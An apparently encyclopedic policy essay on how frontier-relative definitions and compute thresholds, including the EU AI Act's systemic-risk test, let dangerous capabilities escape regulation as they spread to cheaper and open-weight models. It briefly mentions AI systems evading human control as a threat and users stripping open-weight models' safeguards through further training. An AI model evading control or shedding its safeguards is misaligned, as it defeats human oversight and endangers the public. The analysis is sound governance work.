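# Definitions of Dangerous AI That Move with the Frontier, and the Spread of Capabilities to Cheaper Models

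## What it means to define dangerous AI by the frontier

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, unlike narrow models, which do one thing, such as playing chess. Governments and AI companies have written special rules for frontier models because they expect the gravest dangers to come from these models, including help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and AI systems that evade human control. Many of these rules cover a model if it matches or beats the best models of the day. Since the best models keep improving, a model can stop being covered without changing. Meanwhile, newer models that cost far less to build gain the same abilities. Critics fear that dangerous capabilities escape the rules this way.

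In an early definition, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, described frontier AI as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They could not say in advance which models those would be, so they proposed to look first at models that advance the state of the art. Much later usage defines frontier AI by comparison with other models, without reference to danger. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced, and a memo by the Washington think tank Third Way treats "frontier" as a label whose holders constantly change. Anderljung and colleagues expected that once developers had found dangerous capabilities, it would be possible to identify training runs likely to produce them even without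 state-of-the-art performance.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Regulators often sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures a total, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 5,300 such chips for ten weeks.

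Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26, roughly twenty times as much, to train Grok-3, released two years later. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

A compute threshold is a rule that covers models trained with more than a stated number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP belong in its strictest class. Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using this indirect measure. A developer can easily calculate training compute and can estimate it before training starts, so duties can apply while there is still time to act on them. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Evading the threshold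 is hard because a developer that cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model. Training with more compute also costs more (they estimate roughly $7 million for the final run at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26), so a high threshold spares small firms and university laboratories.

The remaining reason is that compute tracks risk, but the support for this is weaker. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error rate on the training task. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to go with greater risk. These relationships are all loose. Specific abilities can appear in jumps while the loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Bengio and colleagues add that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from further training after the main run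 and from extra computing when the model is used. Heim and Koessler's preferred measure, the compute of the main run alone, counts neither. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only as a first filter, and to decide which safeguards a model needs by testing what it can do.

Their paper also identifies the weakness most relevant here, which is that a fixed compute threshold doesn't adjust for gains in algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute produces. As methods improve, models trained just below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP become more capable every year.

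### How capabilities reach cheaper models

Capability diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first models that have it to cheaper models and more developers. Two of its channels are better training methods and distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and the student picks up much of the teacher's skill. Anderljung and colleagues describe an early case from March 2023, when researchers at Stanford tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600 by training Meta's LLaMA model on answers from one of OpenAI's models. They took the result offline over concerns about cost and safety, but left the code and instructions public. Some researchers have since distilled models using as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, according to Bengio and colleagues. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push the frontier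 forward, but it speeds up diffusion even when the developer keeps the teacher's inner workings secret.

Developers lose control of a model's capabilities when they release it openly. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, anyone can download and run. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress that a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. The developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and users can remove its safeguards with some additional training. Openness also has large benefits, since it lets outsiders inspect a model, lets hospitals or governments keep data on their own machines, and reduces the dominance of a few firms. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the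 largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because running and modifying them takes a lot of hardware and skill. Small models lack that protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, which came with compressed versions for local use, and warns that such models may fall below the thresholds that trigger the EU's main duties.

### A speed limit and the fastest tenth of cars

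Suppose a country wants to stop dangerous driving on its motorways. It could set a speed limit of 120 kilometres an hour, or it could order the police to stop the fastest tenth of cars. In the first year, the two rules might catch much the same drivers. But as cars improve and traffic speeds up, a driver doing 150 is no longer among the fastest. Under the fastest-tenth rule, the police would no longer stop him, although a crash at 150 is as deadly as before. He would still be breaking the speed limit, but so would nearly everyone else on the road, and the police have no more officers than before.

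A frontier-indexed definition covers a model based on how it compares with the best current models, like a rule that covers the fastest tenth of cars. A fixed capability threshold works like a speed limit. It covers any model that can do a stated dangerous thing, whatever other models can do. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes capability thresholds as an increasingly popular approach. A compute threshold is like a rule about engine size, which stays fixed even though better engineering lets a smaller engine reach the same speed.

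The comparison with speed limits makes a fixed line look easier to enforce than it is, because police have radar guns and there is no comparably reliable instrument for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies fund, holds in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds link more directly to hazards than compute does, but that used alone they may miss how people will use a system after its release. Testers also need a trained model, whereas a compute figure is available before training.

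### The argument

The worry about definitions tied to the frontier has four premises:

1. The bar rises. As the frontier advances, a model needs more capability each year to count as a frontier model.
2. Capabilities spread. Within a short time, cheaper models can do what only the best models could do before.
3. The danger lasts. A capability that was dangerous in the first model to have it is still dangerous in the cheaper models that have it later.
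4. The label matters. A model outside the definition loses protections that would have reduced the danger.

If all four hold, dangerous models fall out of scope. The position paper *Small models, big threats (2026)* states a closely related conclusion, that compressing advanced capabilities into small, easily deployed models creates security risks that current governance frameworks are not fully equipped to handle.

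Whether the bar rises depends on the wording of each definition. A fixed compute threshold does not rise, but the conclusion can still follow, because more efficient algorithms allow a model with the same capability to be trained with less compute than the threshold. How fast capabilities spread can be measured by the catch-up lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in a given class of cheaper or open models. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. A lag of twenty years would greatly weaken the premise that capabilities spread quickly, and would leave time to adapt.

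More of the dispute is about whether the danger lasts. Those who doubt that it does point to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including other models. If fifty models can already write a certain kind of malicious code, the fifty-first adds little risk. But those models may differ in who can use them and under what supervision. The same capability poses a different risk in a model that runs unsupervised on a laptop than in one behind a company's filters and monitoring, so the first cheap open model to have it may add a good deal of risk.

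How much the label matters depends on what the law attaches to it. Heim and Koessler report that in the EU, providers of models above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Some of this work carries over to cheaper successors, since a test devised for one model can be used on the next. Other laws still apply to a model that has lost the label. Losing the label matters most when nobody would otherwise have tested the model or secured it before release.

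### The case for following the frontier

Defenders of frontier-indexed definitions point out that new dangers have to appear somewhere first. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers may fail to notice them, and that nobody can test a model for every possible task. People know least about the most capable model, whereas they have had time to observe older capabilities and prepare for them. On this view, the delay before cheaper models catch up is useful, provided someone examined the first model closely enough to give warning.

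Regulators also have few staff. The EU's AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even if all 111 officials did nothing else, each would have about one to three models to oversee. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

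As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold written for a handful of giant companies would also come to cover ordinary software from ordinary firms. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, with 61 and 528 as the low and high scenarios for 2030. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues against regulating everything that crosses "yesterday's compute threshold" and asks for a dynamic definition based on capability. Tse and colleagues limit their framework for open-weight models, which spread capabilities most widely, to those at or near the current frontier in risk-relevant fields, to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem.

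These forecasts count models above a compute line, many of which may be harmless. A fixed capability line would avoid part of the objection because it would cover only models that can do the dangerous thing. But if every phone could do it, the rule would cover every phone and would no longer help anyone decide where to focus.

### Three test cases

Suppose a model was the best in the world two years ago, and its developer tested it for dangerous capabilities and added safeguards. Better models have since appeared, but the old one is as capable as it was at release, and customers can still buy access to it. A purely comparative definition would no longer cover it, but a compute threshold would, because the compute used to train it cannot change.

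Now a different company releases a cheap new model that matches the old one. It used a fraction of the compute, perhaps with the help of distillation, and may publish the weights. This model was never at the frontier, so no frontier-indexed rule applied to it, and its training compute may be far below any threshold. Of the three cases, this one fits the argument best. If the weights are open, regulators who later decide to cover the model cannot recall them.

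The remaining case is a narrow model, for example for biology, that is dangerous in one field and weak in general. In one experiment that Anderljung and colleagues cite, researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it returned more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Their definition deliberately excludes such models because, they argue, more targeted laws suit them better. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, which measures models against the state of the art on general benchmarks, also excludes dangerous specialised systems, but allows that auditors might take them on under separate thresholds. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP does not cover biology models either, since Epoch AI searched for any trained with at least that much and found none. The meaning of "narrow" is also disputed. Bengio and colleagues class models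 that predict the structures of many kinds of molecule as general-purpose, because users can adapt them to a variety of tasks. By contrast, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026 (2026)* counts models at the frontier of a specialised field as frontier AI, so the best biology model of its kind would be in scope until a better one replaced it.

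## How definitions tied to the frontier move

There is no generally accepted definition of frontier AI. In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) group the popular definitions by criterion: how a model compares with its rivals, whether it could be dangerous, or how much compute was used to train it. They note that comparative definitions make the frontier a moving boundary. How it moves, and which models it leaves behind, depends on small details of wording, such as whether a model must match or beat its rivals, which rivals count, and the date of the comparison.

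### Matching the most advanced models

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), written for the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park that year, contains the best-known wording. It describes frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work well and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The best models of the day qualify automatically, and older ones stop qualifying as soon as a clearly better model arrives.

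This wording does not settle whether "the most advanced models" means the top one or the top ten, on which tasks a model has to match them, or whether "today" means the day a model is released or the day someone asks. The UK government acknowledged that it was still working out where the frontier lay. Its *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which officials prepared from interviews with more than 50 experts, adopts the same definition but adds that future systems will need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet" it. The best existing models automatically meet a purely comparative definition, so the annex seems to rely on some fixed level of ability that no model had yet reached.

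Other researchers use a looser comparison. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts models "at or near the state of the art" as frontier AI, but does not give a numerical threshold for "near".

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, agreed to voluntary commitments on AI safety. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) uses almost the same definition of frontier AI as the Bletchley summit, but drops the word "today's" and adds AI systems, meaning models together with the software around them. The companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to check how close their models come to them. They also promise not to develop or release a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.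 The closing paragraph limits these promises to frontier models and systems.

The threshold can therefore stay fixed while the set of models it covers changes with the frontier. Suppose a company decides that a model must never give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. If its newest model crosses that threshold but is well behind the best models available, the Seoul promise, read literally, does not cover it. The company can still use its own safety policy to apply its thresholds to every model it makes.

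### No more than a year behind

The Frontier Model Forum started with a stricter test than the British one and later relaxed it. Google's July 2023 announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, so a model that only matched the best did not qualify. The Forum now requires a general-purpose model to outperform "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". A model can therefore qualify even if it is well behind the current best.

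The Forum uses this test to decide who may join, and deliberately made it wider than the current state of the art to bring in more organisations that could contribute. A membership rule that stops covering old models does little harm, but the same rule would cause problems if somebody used it to decide which models need safeguards.

The proposal for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* comes closer to that use. It covers general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the state of the art, judged by their results on many general benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats this as similar to the Forum's test, apart from the addition of systems, but the wordings differ in two other ways that matter as capabilities spread. The Forum accepts results from high-risk capability assessments as well as ordinary benchmarks, so a general-purpose model that is mediocre overall but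 unusually good at hacking could qualify, while an average over general benchmarks could easily miss it. The Forum also requires a model to outperform its older rivals, whereas under the audit proposal a model that only equals the best of exactly a year ago is still "no more than a year behind".

The audit proposal concedes in an appendix that relying on a single 12-month cutoff is a problem, as are time-based cutoffs in general. It uses this one to keep attention on what systems can do. Compute, revenue and spending are poorer guides to that, but they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. According to the proposal, this helps explain why they are more common in regulation. It recommends that any rule containing a time-based cutoff make the cutoff easy to change.

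They also expect any cutoff to burden some harmless systems with audits and miss some dangerous ones. One remedy they mention is letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions. Exemptions can free harmless models from the rules, but they don't help when a dangerous model escapes the rules because it has fallen more than a year behind the frontier.

### Distance from the largest training run

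A regulator can also measure distance from the frontier in training compute. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold. In their sketch, a regulator looks up the largest training run so far and, for the next three months, imposes extra reporting duties on any newly trained model that used at least a tenth as much compute. The cutoff rises in proportion each time somebody completes a larger run.

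By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3 would have raised a cutoff set at one-tenth of the compute of the largest training run to about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train GPT-4. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would have fallen below that cutoff but still exceeded a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

To forecast how many models each kind of threshold would catch, Kumar and Manning started from 296 models released between 2017 and 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They expect the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research experiments and running finished models. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions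 of earlier years. In 2023, for example, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions.

The median forecast for new models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. By contrast, the median number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028.

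Those two results are not directly comparable, because the first counts new models in one year and the second counts every model released so far. Subtracting each year's cumulative median from the next year's gives a rough count of new models per year. By that estimate, the fixed line adds about 22 models in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the relative line adds about 15 a year. The roughly threefold difference in 2028 matters for a small regulator, but it is much smaller than comparing 165 with 15 suggests.

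The relative count is also steady largely because of the method. Kumar and Manning measure each model against the largest of its year and assume that compute will keep dividing among sizes much as before. The total amount of compute then cancels out, so the count stays flat almost automatically. From 2020 to 2023, the count in the database varied more, with 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. All four numbers fall inside the method's ranges for those years, but the ranges are wide, such as 5 to 34 for 2021.

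Kumar and Manning see the appeal of keeping a regulator's workload steady, but add that the choice depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute behind it or from the amount relative to the frontier. Much of the disagreement over frontier-indexed definitions is about this question. If a model is dangerous because it can help with a weapon, that help is just as useful to an attacker after a better model appears, and a rising cutoff exempts models as risky as those it used to cover. If risk instead depends on a model's novelty, or on the lead that defenders with better models have over attackers, it falls as the frontier advances. *Future risks of frontier AI* leans toward the absolute view, despite its comparative definition, because it traces a model's risks to its capabilities and how people use them.

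### A definition by danger that also moves

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI by its potential for severe harm, but they too call it a dynamic category. A model may stop qualifying if society gets better at defending itself or comes to understand the risks better. For instance, a given level of hacking skill is less dangerous if software companies fix flaws faster than attackers can find them. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability, so smaller training runs become a concern. They therefore suggest a compute threshold that falls by a formula as new models score better on standard tests, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

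A better model from a rival company is enough to push an older one out of a comparative definition such as Seoul's, but the older model's status under Anderljung and colleagues' definition changes only if the danger it poses changes.

They also consider having a regulator find the most capable model shown to lack dangerous capabilities and regulate only models it expects to be more capable. This threshold would also rise over time, but only after someone had shown that a model at the new level was safe. One weakness they see is that a model may look inferior to the comparison model in size and data but be riskier because of a new algorithm. Their advice on releasing models is similar. If testers find no severe risk but remain very unsure, developers could monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months, then reclassify it as safe if no clear evidence of severe risk has emerged. The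 Frontier Model Forum's 12-month period, by contrast, ends regardless of what anyone finds.

A definition based on danger requires someone to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. For that reason, some of the paper's authors preferred to define frontier development as work that pushes at the edge of AI capabilities, for example by using more training compute than any system already on the market. That would make the definition a strict comparison again, so a later model trained with the same compute as the leader would never be in scope. The paper also quotes a definition by Toby Shevlane and co-authors, which requires a model to be close to the best and also different from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities, so a sufficiently close copy would not qualify even on the day of its release.

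### How long a match stays in scope

Suppose a developer releases model A, the first with some dangerous capability, and another developer later releases a cheap model that matches it. How long does a definition tied to the frontier cover the cheap model?

Let w be the length of the definition's window in months, and let L be the number of months between the start of the clock and the release of the match. Any model at A's level of capability loses its frontier status w months after the clock starts, so the definition covers the match for w − L months after its release. If L is equal to or greater than w, the definition never covers the match.

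The Frontier Model Forum's test is the simplest case. A frontier model must outperform the models that have been widely available for at least 12 months. The match only equals A, so it can't be a frontier model once A has been widely available for 12 months. With w = 12 and L = 4, the match is a frontier model for eight months. With L = 18, it never is one, even if it is the first model with this capability that anyone can download.

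Other definitions start the clock at a different time. Under the audit proposal, the clock starts when a new model surpasses A's level, because a model falls behind only when another does better. Under "match or exceed", the clock starts at the same moment, but the window is zero. A model that first matches A after the new model appears is never in scope, and one that matches A a month before is in scope for only that month.

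Under a tenfold compute rule, the length of the window depends on how fast training runs grow and how much compute the match used. If A was the largest run of its day, and runs keep growing at Epoch AI's fivefold a year, the largest run will exceed ten times A's compute after about 17 months. A match that used a fifth of A's compute has a window of about five months, and one that used less than a tenth has none. Developers who can reproduce a capability with less compute therefore escape the rule sooner.

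The table applies these rules to one example. Model A appears in month 0, when it is the best model and has the largest training run. A better model follows in month 3. The last row assumes that a regulator keeps comparing models with a record that grows steadily.

| Test | Clock starts | Time in scope for a match released in month 4 | Time in scope for a match released in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
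| Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Month 3, with no window | None | None |
| Outperforms all others widely deployed for 12 months | Month 0 | 8 months | None |
| No more than a year behind the best | Month 3 | 11 months | None |
| At least a tenth of the largest run's compute | Month 0 | About 13 months with A's compute, about 1 month with a fifth of it | None |

Because the Forum's wording compares each model with *other* models, A does not have to outperform itself. It keeps its status until the better model has been widely available for a year, in month 15. Oddly, the cheap match loses its status first, in month 12.

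The number of months a model stays in scope matters more for some duties than for others. If a developer has to test a model before releasing it, a single day in scope is enough, so the duty applies whenever L is smaller than w. Duties that continue after release, such as monitoring for misuse or reporting incidents, require the model to stay in scope throughout. The rule also gives developers near the cutoff a reason to delay release. A company with a matching model ready in month 11 could avoid the Forum's definition by waiting a few weeks, while a company ready in month 4 would have to give up eight months of sales.

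The Forum's clock starts only when a model is "widely deployed." *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, or sell versions with fewer safeguards only to certain customers. Such use would not start the clock, so it keeps later models with the same capabilities in scope for longer. Suppose a company keeps a model to itself for six months before general release, and a rival matches it in the tenth month. The rival's model would stay in scope for two more months if the clock started when the capability first appeared, but for eight under the Forum's test. The audit proposal does not specify whether an unreleased model can set the state of the art.

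### The three test cases

The definitions differ on whether they still cover a two-year-old model that was once the best in the world and is still on sale. The Forum's test drops it a year after an equal or better rival becomes widely available, and the audit definition drops it a year after the state of the art moves past it. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run would by now have used 25 times as much as this model, so a tenfold test applied today would exclude it too. But Kumar and Manning's sketch tests models when developers train them, and a law built that way could let a model keep its label. The audit proposal rules this out by counting a system only while it remains within the one-year lag. The Seoul commitments leave this unspecified.

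An old model can also improve after its release. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, lists cheap ways to strengthen an existing model, including better prompts, access to tools such as web browsers, and software that lets the model carry out long tasks step by step. For this reason, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* ties the boundary of the frontier to tools, permissions and operating environments as well as to technical progress. Definitions that include systems, like those of the Seoul commitments and the audit proposal, could bring an old model back into scope if it becomes part of a strong new product.

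Whether a cheap new model that matches the old one is ever in scope depends on L. It is in scope for some time if it follows quickly, and never if it follows slowly. Measurements of catch-up times are needed to show which is more common. If the model's weights are open, the audit proposal largely doesn't cover it in any case, because its framework is designed for closed models, where the main obstacle is getting access. In 2023 the British government's advisers already thought it almost certain that open-source models would go on improving behind the frontier, and that they would pose "different regulatory challenges", but the advisers' comparative definition does not cover such models.

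The narrow biology model fails all of these tests, either because it isn't general-purpose or because it used too little compute. The Forum's allowance for high-risk capability assessments applies only to general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover this one. At Bletchley, the UK government kept its definition and added a second category to the summit's agenda, for specific narrow systems with potentially dangerous capabilities. It reasoned that nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be, or how far general systems might use narrow ones as tools. Anderljung and colleagues count a general model as frontier AI if somebody could adapt it to cause severe harm, even if the harm is confined to a single field. They leave purpose-built narrow models to other laws, partly because it is easier to hold a developer liable for building something dangerous on purpose.

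### If the frontier stalls

All of this assumes that better models keep coming. Suppose instead that model A remains the best that anybody can build for several years.

Because the frontier has stopped moving, a "match or exceed" definition covers every rival that catches up, including cheap ones, for as long as the standstill lasts. Under the Forum's test, once A has been widely available for a year, models that only equal it don't qualify, because they don't outperform it. A itself qualifies only until some equal has also been available for a year. After that, read literally, the test counts no model as frontier, although all the dangerous ones are still on sale.

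According to the audit proposal, a slowdown would leave very few systems in its scope. If the gap between the best model now and the best of a year ago shrinks to nothing, a system has to equal the leader to qualify, and one that scores a point lower drops out although it may be nearly as dangerous. The number in scope stays small only while few developers match the leader, because every system that does remains in scope. Faster progress widens the gap and brings in systems much weaker than the leader.

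Under a compute rule, the cutoff changes with the size of training runs, regardless of how capability changes. If the largest run stops growing, the cutoff stays fixed at a tenth of that run's compute and works like a fixed compute threshold.

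## The European Union's test for models with systemic risk

The European Union has written a definition much like the Bletchley one into binding law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is the company or other body that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. The Act defines this class by combining a comparison with the most advanced models and a fixed compute threshold. As the frontier moves, more models will exceed the threshold even though they are less capable than the most advanced ones.

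### From systemic risk to the most advanced models

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.

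Together, the definitions mean that a model well behind the leaders cannot pose a systemic risk in the legal sense, however much harm it could do. If the best model of 2026 can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and a model released in 2028 can do the same but is well behind the best of that year, only the 2026 model legally poses a systemic risk. This holds even if nobody has found that the danger has passed.

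The word "recorded" could also refer to the level that the most advanced models had reached when legislators wrote the Act, which would make the threshold fixed. The European Commission, the EU's executive and the only body that can enforce these rules, rejects that reading in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It expects the level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve, and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities". Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

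### The compute presumption

Article 51, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because comparing models takes testing, the Act also presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

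A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main run begins and to keep tracking it afterwards, since later training counts too.

A model trained with less compute than the threshold can still belong to the class. One trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched today's leaders would belong automatically. But the Commission currently recognises a duty to notify only when a model crosses the threshold or when a provider heavily modifies a model already in the class. The provider of the cheaper model would therefore have the other duties of the class but would not have to tell the Commission about the model. In practice, compute largely determines which models the Commission learns about.

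Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, so that it continues to "reflect the state of the art". It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, but leading developers' training runs have been growing so fast that following the state of the art would probably mean raising it. Limiting the regulator's workload would probably also mean raising it, since forecasts put well over a hundred models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

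The threshold has not changed so far. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026), but Holistic AI finds Article 51 unchanged since its adoption.

### Arguing a way out

A provider that notifies the European Commission may argue in the same submission that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission sets out two ways to make this argument.

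One way for a provider to rebut the presumption is to show that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute used to train it. The provider submits benchmark results, or forecasts if training is still under way, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, data and expected use of tools. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification" and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold.

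A provider can also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission doesn't count existing or planned safeguards in this argument, because the provider must keep assessing and reducing the risks that make them necessary. Making a model safer therefore doesn't remove it from the class, although showing that other companies' models are more capable can.

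Submitting arguments does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can later bring the model back into the class.

This exception matters more as the frontier moves further beyond 10^25 FLOP. In 2023 OpenAI could hardly have claimed that GPT-4, trained with about twice that much compute, was behind the leading models. A company that trains a new model with the same compute today will probably get something better than GPT-4 but still far behind the best models, and its benchmark results would support a claim to the exception. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the Act's drafters expected few such cases, but more providers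 should be able to make that claim every year.

If the Commission accepts providers' arguments that their models are behind the leaders, the comparison with the leaders becomes the real test, and the compute threshold only determines who has to apply for an exemption. If it refuses to exempt providers whose models are plainly behind, it contradicts its own reading of high-impact capabilities.

### What keeps a model in the class

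Several features of the Act work against this kind of leakage. The most important is that duties last for a model's whole lifecycle. The European Commission interprets the lifecycle as starting with the main training run and lasting for as long as the model is on the market and in use. It includes anything the provider later does to the model, such as additional training. Throughout the lifecycle, the provider must keep assessing and reducing systemic risks and protecting the model against theft, so it can't escape these duties by releasing an upgrade under a new name.

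The rules are looser when somebody else modifies the model. In principle, the modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If it did, and the original model was classed as having systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one has it too. But that threshold is very high for the modifications that worry safety researchers most. Removing an open-weight model's safeguards takes only some additional training, and can make the model much more dangerous without making it more capable. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test.

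The European Commission can also add models on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission presents this power as a way to cover models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. It must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which include a model's training compute, its benchmark results, the number of tasks it can do without further training, the kinds of input and output it handles (such as biological sequences), and its reach. As adopted, the annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

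Reach is the criterion least affected by the moving frontier, because a model doesn't lose customers merely because a better one exists, although it may lose them in time. The capability criterion is weaker than it looks, because the Commission has to find capabilities equivalent to high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced models. On that basis, a model two years behind the leaders is no easier to designate than to classify in the ordinary way.

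### Whether a classified model can age out

A provider whose model the Commission designated as equivalent can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and a more capable competing model would presumably count as one. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait at least another six months to ask again.

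The European Commission describes no reassessment procedure for a model that entered the class through the compute presumption. Providers make their arguments against classification when they notify the Commission, and the right to reassessment applies only to models designated as equivalent. Because the training compute of a finished model can't fall, on the Commission's account a model classified this way stays in the class as it ages, unless the Commission raises the threshold. The guidelines do not explain what would then happen to models already classified.

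A provider could still go to court. Article 51 covers a model that *has* high-impact capabilities, and the Commission insists that the standard moves. The provider could argue that a model that no longer matches the leaders no longer has those capabilities, and that it makes little sense to give designated models an exit but deny one to models covered only by a presumption. The Commission's best reply is probably that the lifecycle duty would mean little if any new release by a competitor could end it. Until a court decides, the EU rule is much harder for old models to leave than any of the comparative definitions in the previous section, and only newly notified models benefit from the movement of the frontier.

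The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they meet their duties. The Code's safety chapter lets a signatory do less testing on a model that it can show to be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the two models must have no known differences that would be likely to raise the risk. The signatory then does not need the outside evaluators that the Code otherwise requires.

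This reduces the provider's obligations but keeps the model in the class, so the provider still has to report serious incidents and protect the model, for instance. The rule compares the model with one that someone has examined and judged acceptable, so it relaxes obligations when there is evidence of safety, whereas the notification exit relaxes them because a competitor has pulled ahead. The rule is less useful to a company that copies a rival's capabilities, because the signatory has to know the reference model well, including its design and safeguards. That is easy for its own models and hard for a competitor's closed one.

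### Measuring "most advanced" with benchmarks
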